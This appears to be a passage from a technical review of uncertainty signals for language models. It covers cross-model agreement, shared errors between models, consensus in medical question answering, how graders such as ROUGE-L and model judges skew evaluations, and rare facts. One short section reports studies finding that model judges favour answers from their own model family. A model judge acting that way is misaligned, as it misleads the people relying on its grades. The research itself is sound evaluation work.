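Aleatoric uncertainty is the distance between a model's own answers, and total uncertainty is the distance between its answers and those of other models, averaged over several models. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. On the Elkie Brooks figures, aleatoric uncertainty would be 0.18 and total uncertainty 0.92, which leaves 0.74 for epistemic uncertainty. If a model's answers were scattered and matched another model's answers about as often as they matched each other, epistemic uncertainty would be near zero. It is high only when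 a model consistently gives an answer that other models don't, as happens when it makes a consistent error that they don't share.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models, each from a different developer and with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten free-text tasks. They measured similarity, instead of entailment, between numerical representations of the answers, and used a larger Llama model to grade the answers. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared sampling ten answers from one model with sampling two from each of the five. The table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over the five models.

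| Task | Ten answers from one model | Two answers from each of five models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that link several facts) | 0.582 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.742 | 0.867 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.603 | 0.707 |
| Natural Questions | 0.676 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| AmbigQA | 0.716 | 0.753 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.617 | 0.651 |
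| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.557 |

The average AUROC rose on every task, but two of the three largest gains, on CoQA and translation, are based on few errors. Each task had only 100 prompts, and each model made between three and nine mistakes on CoQA and translation. AUROC fell in 8 of the 50 combinations of model and task, five of them with Llama. On GSM8K, where Llama was the most accurate of the five models, its AUROC dropped from 0.727 to 0.626, probably because weaker models disagreed with its correct answers.

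Hamidieh and colleagues also tested larger samples from a single model on TriviaQA. Twenty answers from one model gave an AUROC of 0.77, averaged over the five models, while one answer from each of the five gave 0.89. This gap is larger than the one in the table, and they don't explain why, so the size of the advantage from using several models is uncertain.

Among the third of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, wrong answers had higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. The difference was also clear among the most confident 5% of answers, and it shrank as aleatoric uncertainty rose. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a two-stage rule like Xue and colleagues' skips the cases where a second model would help most.

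The benefit for abstention depends on how many answers the system withholds. At 80% coverage, the new signal raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA, but lowered it from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA. The area under the curve of error against coverage improved on all ten tasks, so most of the gain must come at lower coverage.

The signal was also better for larger models on SimpleQA, but still not good. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

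### What agreement is worth when models share errors

All of this assumes that models seldom make the same mistake. Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions and each gets 70 right. The system answers only when they agree. The table compares two cases. In the first, the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. In the second, both models are right on 60 questions and give the same wrong answer on 15.

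| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49 | 60 |
| Exactly one right | 42 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 15 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 5 |
| Coverage | 52% | 75% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 94% | 80% |
| First model's wrong answers withheld | 90% | 50% |
| First model's right answers withheld | 30% | 14% |

In the first case, the models are right on 49 of the 52 questions where they agree, or 94%. In the second, they are right on 60 of 75, or 80%, which is only ten points better than asking one model and never abstaining. Someone who looked only at how often the models agreed would prefer the second pair.

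In the second case, the models failed on the same questions more often (20 instead of 9) and, when they did, chose the same wrong answer more often (75% of the time instead of 33%). The first change alone would have left accuracy at about 90%, and the second alone at about 88%. Shared failures do little harm to abstention if the wrong answers differ, because the disagreement is a reason to abstain. Studies of correlated errors don't always distinguish failing on the same questions from giving the same wrong answer.

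### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared errors. It uses published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

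When two models both answered a question wrong, sharing a developer raised the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM. The regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Some pairs were much more alike than their names suggest, such as a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection.

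These rates don't prove that the models learned the same falsehoods. Test writers make some wrong options tempting, so even unrelated models would pick the same wrong option more often than if they guessed at random. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are also marked as sharing a mistake. But a system that relies on agreement can still accept a tempting wrong answer, whatever led the models to choose it.

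More recent work also finds that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In a small check, Ding also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some of their confident errors.

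*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the first effect, failing on the same questions, in 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. The measure was the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. On a mix of subjects, it averaged 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing a second model from another developer therefore made errors only slightly less correlated.

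The shared-errors case in the table has a correlation of 0.52, which is somewhat pessimistic but plausible. If two models are each 70% accurate, their errors have a correlation of 0.46 (Chen's average over all pairs), and they give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong (HELM's rate), then the answers they agree on would be about 84% accurate. The 0.46 and 60% figures come from different models and questions, so this is only a rough estimate.

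Chen also tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was about 7, so pairwise correlations can understate how often a large group fails together. No method of choosing among the models' answers can get those 17 problems right. A system could still abstain on them if the models' wrong answers differed, which is more likely when the answer can be any number than when there are four options.

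Different models also share errors in programming and forecasting. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but programs from different models failed together less often than programs from one model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Forecasts are a special case, however, because a surprising outcome makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

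A second model is usually a better check than another sample from the first, but a much weaker one than a source whose errors are independent of the first model's.

### How a consensus formed

Even when the final agreement is unreliable, the way the answers came to agree may be informative. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this on medical exam questions. Its main experiments used eight samples from one model, Qwen3-8B, so the "consensus" is among samples rather than different models. Both kinds of consensus can fail for the same reason, because all the answers may rest on the same misconception.

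If the eight answers disagree, the system searches a collection of medical texts for evidence on the disputed point, adds the documents it finds to the prompt, and draws eight new answers. It stops when all eight agree or after eight rounds. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions (59%), and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, which has much harder questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

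Because the system stops once the answers agree, the final vote is nearly always unanimous, and its AUROC on MedQA was only 0.512. The number of rounds was more informative. The error rate was 13.4% for answers that were unanimous from the start and 58.2% for those agreed on in the fourth round. The prompt for later rounds also included an instruction to answer in a way that would reduce disagreement, so some of the late agreement probably reflected only that instruction.

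Wang, Wang and Yang combined 34 features of this history, including how long a minority answer survived and how often the search returned the same documents, into one score. Its AUROC on MedQA was 0.696, much higher than that of the final vote but barely higher than the 0.681 for the entropy of the first eight answers, which a system can calculate from its first round alone. On the medical questions in MMLU-Pro, the combined score and the entropy were practically equal (0.704 and 0.703).

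Unanimous first-round answers have no history of disagreement, so the team tested them in two other ways. One uses an entailment model to check whether the conclusions of the eight explanations support one another, on the theory that samples that share a mistake will have different justifications for it. This had an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA, slightly better than chance.

In the other test, the model writes search queries for evidence that might support a different answer, the system retrieves documents, and the model answers eight more times with those documents in its prompt. The signal is the share of new answers that match the original. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the questions where the original unanimous answer was wrong, and for 3.3% to 5.5% of those where it was right. On MedQA, the signal had an AUROC of 0.642, which rose to 0.685 when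 it was combined with the comparison of reasons.

These results look better than those of COMPETE, where opposing passages made ChatGPT abandon more than half of its correct answers on MMLU. One likely reason is that the documents came from a real collection, whereas a model wrote COMPETE's passages to support a chosen answer. Control experiments support this explanation. An instruction to challenge the consensus, without any documents, changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones. The result also depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B abandoned up to 28.3% of its correct unanimous answers.

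The test still missed most errors, because at least 73% of the wrong unanimous answers remained unchanged despite the counter-evidence. It also needs a searchable collection of reliable documents, and it took longer than producing the original answers (a median of 114 seconds, compared with 72).

Wang, Wang and Yang set a threshold using labelled questions and a statistical test that limits the error rate with a stated confidence. With a limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of its answers were wrong. Answering every unanimous question would have produced an error rate of 13.4%, which is already below the limit. Withholding nearly half of the answers therefore reduced the error rate by only 4.4 percentage points. With a larger labelled set, the system could meet a 10% limit, but it then answered only 22% of the unanimous questions.

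### Choosing a second model

A second model is most useful for deciding when to abstain if it gets the same questions right as the first, so that it confirms correct answers, and gives different answers when both are wrong. Voting, by contrast, benefits from models that get different questions right. Hamidieh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Across their tasks, epistemic uncertainty worked better the more the models' correct answers overlapped (a correlation of 0.72), and worse the more an ideal choice among the models would have improved accuracy (−0.72).

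Another developer's model is a sensible starting point. Hamidieh and colleagues found that altered copies of the same model, made by adding random noise to its parameters, helped less than models from other developers. Training the same model again may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds had more strongly correlated errors (0.36 to 0.39) than different models did on average (0.24). But it also found that using models from different families did not consistently make errors more diverse.

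The partner should also be reasonably accurate, though it needn't be as strong as the target. Xue and colleagues got the best results from their strongest verifier when they set no limit on cost, but weaker verifiers also helped. In Hamidieh and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, a partner less than half the size of the target still improved the signal, and larger partners improved it more. But accuracy alone is a poor criterion, because more accurate models tend to share more errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) therefore selects groups of models using a statistical model that accounts for both their accuracy and their correlated errors.

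A weaker partner can be the better one. Suppose the target is right on 70 of 100 questions, and the partner from the shared-errors case is replaced with one that is right on only 60. Suppose also that both models are right on 48 questions and both are wrong on 18, but they give the same wrong answer on only 6. The target is then right on 48 of the 54 questions where they agree, or 89%, compared with 80% for the stronger partner. The system withholds 80% of the target's wrong answers instead of 50%, but also 31% of its right ones instead of 14%. Agreement with the weaker partner has an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the stronger one.

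A user can measure this by running each candidate model on the same held-out labelled questions and counting the outcomes in the table above. The first count to check is how often both models give the same wrong answer, since checking for agreement won't catch those errors. The set has to be fairly large, because both models will be wrong on only a fraction of it. If both are wrong on 20% of 200 questions, the estimated share of those 40 cases in which their answers match has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

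Using more than one partner model can help if the budget allows it. In Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments, the signal kept improving up to five models, and adding a second partner usually improved it most.

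## How the grading of answers changes which signal looks best

Any comparison of signals, including a count of shared errors, requires labeling each answer as right or wrong. AUROC, calibration error and selective risk are all calculated as if the grader's labels were correct. A program can grade multiple-choice questions by comparing letters, so most grading mistakes there come from a faulty answer key or from misreading the model's choice. On open questions, graders also differ in which wordings of the right answer they accept.

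### Six graders and an answer each gets wrong

Most graders compare the model's answer with a reference answer that comes with the question.

| Grader | Accepts an answer if | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | it is identical to the reference, apart from capitals and punctuation | Rejects "Published in 1813" when the reference is "1813" |
| Substring match | the reference appears somewhere in it | Accepts "1811, 1812 or 1813" when the reference is "1813" |
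| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | it shares enough words with the reference, in the same order | Accepts "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes" |
| Embedding similarity | its numerical representation is close enough to the reference's | May accept "born in 1831" when the reference is "born in 1813" |
| Model judge | another language model, shown the question and the reference, calls it correct | May reject an answer that matches the reference if the judge has learned a different answer |
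| Human review | a person decides that it means the same as the reference | Rejects "Nobody" as an answer to "Who became Prime Minister of Canada in November last year?" |

The example with the episodes comes from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), an audit of methods for detecting hallucinations. The question about Canada is from TriviaQA, which gives Justin Trudeau as the reference answer. That answer was right when the question was written, but in most years nobody takes the office in November. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, 2025) found that this was one of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their model judges disagreed most. Most of those 15 questions had an obvious labelling problem. For one about the actor Donald Sutherland, the accepted answers included "County of Sutherland". A careful person who compares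 answers only with the reference will reproduce some of these mistakes.

Many studies of confidence signals have relied on ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference, and the usual score is their harmonic mean, F1. If the reference is a single word and an answer of *n* words contains it, the score is 2/(*n* + 1). With a cut-off of 0.3, the answer passes only if it has five words or fewer, and with a cut-off of 0.5, three or fewer. "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15 against the reference "1813", so it fails under either cut-off.

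The related measures ROUGE-2 and BLEU, which compare sequences of words, can fail on even simpler answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that common implementations return zero whenever either text has fewer than two words (ROUGE-2) or four (BLEU). Most references in these question sets have one or two words, so BLEU can mark an answer wrong even when it is identical to the reference.

Embedding similarity isn't clearly better than word-overlap measures such as ROUGE-L, although it was meant to recognize different wordings. In *The Illusion of Progress*, BERTScore, a common embedding measure, separated the Llama answers that a model judge accepted from those it rejected with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.88 for ROUGE-L.

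### Errors unrelated to the signal

Grading errors do the least harm when they have nothing to do with the signal. Among the answers that are really right, the grader then rejects those with high and low signals equally often, and the same holds for its mistakes on wrong answers. Let *r* be the share of answers graded right that are right, and *w* the share of answers graded wrong that are wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the AUROC that an evaluator would measure in this case. Their result simplifies to

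measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*r* + *w* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

The factor *r* + *w* − 1 is the same for every signal. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for labels that carry no information about correctness. Between these values, it moves every AUROC towards 0.5 without changing how the signals rank. The ranking reverses only if *r* + *w* falls below 1, which means the labels are negatively correlated with correctness. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) contains an equivalent formula, from research on training classifiers with corrupted labels.

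Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler version for the case where half of the answers are right and the grader flips each label with probability *p*:

measured AUROC = (1 − 2*p*) × true AUROC + *p*.

With *p* = 0.1, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.74. The same rate of flips lowers the measured AUROC more when most answers are right. If a model is right 90% of the time, half of the answers that the grader marks wrong are actually right, and the general formula gives a measured AUROC of 0.65. A signal can therefore seem to work less well on a more accurate model even if it ranks that model's answers equally well.

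The gaps between signals shrink by the same factor, so it takes more questions to show that one signal is better than another. In a finite set, wrong labels can also happen to fall on answers where they distort the result more than average. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes the average effect of a few wrong labels from the worst case. Suppose a signal perfectly ranks 100 answers, half of them right. Five random grading errors lower its AUROC to about 0.95. If the errors instead fall on the three right answers with the highest signal values and the two wrong answers with the lowest, the AUROC drops to 0.90.

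### Errors with the same cause as the signal

The ranking of the signals is no longer reliable when something affects both the signal and the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. Four of the right answers and two of the wrong ones are short, and the rest are long. One signal is shortness. The other is agreement, which is high for five of the right answers, including both long ones, and for one of the wrong answers.

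There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking by shortness puts the right answer first in 8 pairs and ties in 12. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (8 + 6)/24, or 0.58. Ranking by agreement puts the right answer first in 15 pairs and ties in 8, which gives 19/24, or 0.79.

If the grader is ROUGE-L and it rejects the two long correct answers, four answers count as right and six as wrong, which again makes 24 pairs. Shortness ranks the answer graded right higher in 16 pairs and ties in 8, for an AUROC of 0.83. Agreement ranks it higher in 9 and ties in 12, for an AUROC of 0.63.

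| Signal | Correct labels | Two right answers rejected at random (average) | Both long right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Agreement | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

In each of the last two columns, the grader makes two mistakes and is 80% accurate. Random mistakes lower the scores of both signals, but agreement still scores higher. When the mistakes depend on length, the nearly useless signal scores much higher than agreement. Agreement's score drops because agreement was high on two correct answers that the grader marked wrong. Judging a grader therefore requires knowing which answers it gets wrong as well as its overall accuracy.

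### The test by Santilli and colleagues

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by changing the grader while keeping the models, questions and signals fixed. Four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) answered questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA and SQuAD. For SQuAD, the prompt also included the passage containing the answer. The prompt asked for one brief but complete sentence, so even a good answer would usually be longer than the reference.

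They compared eight signals, including the probability of the whole answer, perplexity (which averages over the answer's tokens), semantic entropy, and classifiers trained on the model's internal states. They graded the answers in seven ways: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score from SQuAD, two embedding measures (BERTScore and SentenceBERT), AlignScore (a small model trained to compare texts), and Qwen2.5-72B, a large model prompted to act as judge.

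Both the AUROCs and the ranking of the signals changed with the grader. The clearest case was answer length, which the team included as a baseline. It was competitive with the serious signals under word overlap and embedding similarity but came last under the model-based graders. The rankings of answer probability, perplexity and the trained classifiers also changed a great deal.

Answer length explains at least part of this. The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, each below 1, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. ROUGE-L's F1 score also falls with length. A long correct answer can therefore get a low probability and also be graded as wrong, and the evaluation then credits answer probability with detecting an error. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the same effect made answer probability rank too high in an earlier benchmark.

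Four people graded each of 450 answers, 150 from each question set except SQuAD, as a check on the automatic graders. They were told to compare meanings and ignore their own knowledge. The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed with them best, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that uses only recall and requires every word of the reference. Rankings of the signals were also more consistent under these three graders. Most of the other word-overlap and embedding measures agreed poorly with people. Some gave nearly every answer the same label at the cut-offs used in earlier studies, and the best cut-off varied between question sets.

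The recall version of ROUGE-L avoids the length problem because extra words don't lower its score. But, as with substring matching, a model can pass by listing several candidate answers. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using a model as the judge, and checking it against human judgments before applying it to a new task.

The human check covered only 450 answers, all from Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was a larger model from the same family. The judge's agreement with people on those answers doesn't establish that it was equally accurate, or equally strict, with answers from Mistral and Falcon. Most of the signals also need token probabilities, so the exact rankings are weak evidence about methods that use only text. The problem still applies to those methods, because a longer answer has more details on which an entailment model can find samples to differ, which can lower sampled agreement.

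### Reversals with larger numbers

*The Illusion of Progress* gives figures for a similar reversal. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grading their answers both with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The table shows the results for Mistral on Natural Questions, with and without five examples of short answers in the prompt.

| | ROUGE-L, no examples | Judge, no examples | ROUGE-L, five examples | Judge, five examples |
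|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers graded right | 7.8% | 39.0% | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| AUROC of answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.879 | 0.664 |
| AUROC of perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.804 | 0.632 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.772 | 0.734 |

Semantic entropy is the worst of the three signals when ROUGE-L grades the answers, and answer length is the best. When the judge grades them, semantic entropy is clearly the best. If the judge is roughly right, ROUGE-L rejected at least four fifths of the correct answers that Mistral gave without examples. The prompt had asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but Mistral often didn't follow this instruction.

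The examples brought the two graders' results closer because they made the model's answers more like the references. On TriviaQA with examples, where Llama's answers were short, changing the grader had little effect. Semantic entropy scored 0.800 under ROUGE-L and 0.849 under the judge, while length scored 0.620 and 0.640. Word overlap is therefore a tolerable grader when answers are short.

The perplexity row deserves some caution. None of the more than 200 AUROC values in the paper's full results is below 0.5, although several are close, which suggests that the evaluators reversed any signal that ranked answers backwards. A user would need labelled questions to do the same. The headline figure, a fall in performance of up to 45.9%, is the drop in perplexity's AUROC divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score of 0.852, the drop is 31%.

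In another experiment, the team repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964. The extra length made the ROUGE-L labels easier to predict without making the signal better at finding errors.

Grading mistakes can also let a researcher make an ordinary signal look like a leading one, by trying several graders and reporting the most favourable result. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each signal ranked among the top three across their question-answering tests. Perplexity did so in 12.5% of cases under the average of several model judges, but in 44.4% when they chose the most favourable grader each time. The same change raised semantic entropy from 12.5% to 33.3%, P(True) from 25.0% to 37.5%, and answer length from 31.2% to 56.2%.

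The grader affects the finished system as well as the comparison. If it labels the held-out questions used to set the threshold, its mistakes affect the threshold too. A system tuned for 80% accuracy under a grader that rejects most right answers would withhold far too many answers. A classifier trained on such labels may learn to predict the grader's mistakes along with the model's.

### Mistakes that model judges make

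Model judges avoid most of the problems with wording, but their own knowledge can conflict with the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such conflicts in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced the references in four question sets with wrong answers and asked thirteen judges to grade two candidate answers for each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that followed its instructions would accept whichever candidate matched the reference in the prompt.

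On SciQ, the set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of the candidates correctly with the original references. When the references were randomly replaced with other answers of the same type, it graded 49.8% correctly, about what a judge would score by rejecting every candidate. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The most common mistake was rejecting a candidate that matched the new reference. Accuracy barely dropped when the new reference agreed with the judge's own answer, which suggests that the errors come from a conflict between the reference and what the judge knows, not from a general failure to follow instructions.

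More detailed instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't remove it either, but their results are more encouraging. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any set, and the version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason fell from 99.0% to 85.2% on SciQ, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. *Task Matters* (2025) had people check GPT-4o's grades and found that it, too, relied on its own knowledge. The paper warns that newer models could be worse, but it bases this on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in a different task.

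References in ordinary question sets are mostly right, so these accuracy figures don't apply to normal grading. The conflict arises when the reference is wrong or out of date, or when the judge has learned a falsehood. The last case matters most for signals that use other models. Suppose a target model correctly names Chris Rea, but a second model and the judge have both learned that the singer was Elkie Brooks. Cross-model agreement is low, and the judge may reject the right answer. If it does, the evaluation counts the low agreement as a correctly detected error. Shared misconceptions can therefore make agreement between models look like a better signal than it is.

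Judges may also favour text from their own model or family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares each judge's preferences with those of people and of six unrelated judges, and finds an excess preference for the related model in most pairs. A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the preference alone is weak evidence of bias. To control for quality, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) takes the same answer to a medical question and compares the rank given by the model that wrote it with the rank given by outside judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some published measures of self-preference contain false positives, so the size of the bias is still in dispute.

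All three concern judges that choose between answers or rank them. Such preferences have less influence on a judge that compares a short answer with a reference. Even if that judge is lenient towards models from its own family, the formula for unrelated errors applies as long as the leniency is the same for answers with high and low signals, so the ranking of signals on a single model's answers does not change. The leniency would still distort a comparison of how well one signal works on two different models.

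### One model as both signal and grader

Using the same model for the signal and the grade is the most direct way to create a shared cause. If a model assigns a false answer a high probability of being true, it may also accept that answer when acting as the judge, even with the reference answer available. Santilli and colleagues identify this risk but did not measure it. They expect it to be limited because judges make relatively few errors.

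A few grading errors may be enough to change which signal looks best. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, then calls 60 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones true. These verdicts have an AUROC of 0.68. Suppose the same model then grades the answers and makes five mistakes, all in line with its earlier verdicts. It accepts three wrong answers that it had called true and rejects two right answers that it had called false. The measured AUROC rises to 0.74. Five mistakes unrelated to the verdicts would have lowered it to about 0.66 on average.

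The grader is 95% accurate in both cases, but the estimates differ by 0.08, which is as large as many of the reported differences between signals. Including a reference answer in the grader's prompt should prevent most such mistakes, so the real effect may be smaller. Using a grader from another developer only reduces the risk, since models from different developers often make the same errors.

### Checks for a credible comparison

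Evaluators should choose the grader, its prompt, any cut-off and the direction of each signal before they see how the signals perform. They should also apply every signal to the same answers, because otherwise a difference in AUROC between two signals may come from the answers.

Answer length is a useful baseline that takes little compute. If it does nearly as well as the proposed signals, evaluators should check whether the grader rejects correct long answers. A low share of answers graded correct, such as Mistral's 7.8% under ROUGE-L, is another warning sign.

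A person should then grade a sample of the answers without seeing the signals or the original grades. Hamidieh and colleagues used Llama-3-70B as their judge, checked 100 Mistral answers by hand, and disagreed with fewer than 6% of its grades. A second judge changed at most 2 of 100 labels. These results are good, but the hand-checked answers came from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, where wrong answers are more common than on CoQA. If a model got 5 of 100 CoQA answers wrong and the judge misgraded 5 of the 100 at random, about half of the answers marked incorrect would be correct.

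The sample also needs to show whether the judge's errors depend on the signal. In a random sample of 200 answers, a judge with a 5% error rate makes about ten mistakes. If seven fall on answers with low agreement and three on answers with high agreement, the difference could easily be due to chance. A larger sample with equal numbers of high- and low-signal answers would be better, with wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers counted separately in each group.

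Using several judges shows how much the result depends on any one of them. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests, the AUROC from a single judge had a standard deviation of up to 0.04 across judges, prompts and repeated runs. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges halved this standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges added little. Halving is the expected result of averaging four independent draws, but averaging does not remove mistakes that all the judges share. Evaluators should therefore report both the average and whether the order of the signals changes from judge to judge. They can also inspect the questions on which the judges disagree and remove faulty ones, as long as they do this without looking at the signals.

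Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answers exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests and writing tasks with strict formal constraints. Exact checks can also be used to test judges. On the writing tasks, where many different texts were correct, only the largest judges, with a specially adapted prompt, produced a ranking of the signals similar to the one from exact checking. A signal that does well at programming may still fail on facts, so factual questions with carefully checked references are still needed.

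## Facts that are rarely mentioned in training text

Most of the results so far are averages over questions about both famous and obscure subjects. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as following a steep power law, in which a few subjects appear constantly and most appear very rarely. Long-tail facts are facts about the rarely mentioned subjects. Models get these facts wrong more often, so a system most needs a reliable sign of uncertainty when answering questions about them.

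### Measuring rarity

Many developers don't publish their training text, so researchers use public sources to estimate how rarely a fact appears in it. Two papers from 2022 introduced the measures that most later work follows.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a question set called PopQA from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They sampled facts covering 16 relationships and turned them into about 14,000 questions with templates such as "What is [subject]'s occupation?" They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters did almost as well on those 4,000 (15%), so GPT-3's extra size helped mainly with better-known subjects.

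In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its right answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when this count was 10, and above 55% when it was 10,000. The count is rough, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

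Two further tests suggest that the lack of documents causes the errors. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, so these questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model after deleting the documents for selected questions, and its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents.

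Page views and Kandpal and colleagues' document count can disagree. One question in SimpleQA asks for the date Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold. The singer's page presumably gets many views, but few documents are likely to give the date. Page views are easier to use because a system can look them up before the model answers. The document count requires the right answer, which a working system doesn't have, although the system could count documents that mention the subject and the model's own answer.

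A subject's popularity also affects some models more than others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured popularity by the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 0.37 for the least popular group to 0.48 for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout's precision stayed between 0.43 and 0.46, but in every group the model produced less than a tenth of the known facts.

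### Scattered guesses and default answers

A model that hasn't learned a fact may guess differently each time it is asked, or it may repeat the same famous name or typical value. The table shows an invented example of each case, and all ten sampled answers are wrong in both.

| | Who directed a little-known film? | What was a little-known botanist's occupation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | Nine different names, one of them twice | "Politician" nine times, "writer" once |
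| Plurality share | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 2.16 | 0.33 |
| System with a plurality threshold of 0.7 | Abstains | Answers "politician" |

The model has learned neither fact. Its answers vary more for the director than for the occupation because a few occupations are much more common than the rest, while no director is an obvious guess. Mallen and colleagues found that when a type of question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for questions about colour.

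The answer "Elkie Brooks" was a mistake about one particular song, whereas a default answer involves no belief about the subject and will sometimes be right. Suppose 40% of the obscure people in a set of questions are politicians, and the model answers "politician" for everyone in every sample. Accuracy is then 40%. Agreement is perfect on every question, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Chauhan (2026) tested in *DECK* how often answers about rare subjects agree. He drew five answers to each of 500 PopQA questions from three models and split the questions at the agreement score that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the share of questions above that score. Rare subjects have at most 100 monthly page views, and popular ones have at least 10,000.

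| Model | Rare subjects (115 questions) | Popular subjects (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 69% |

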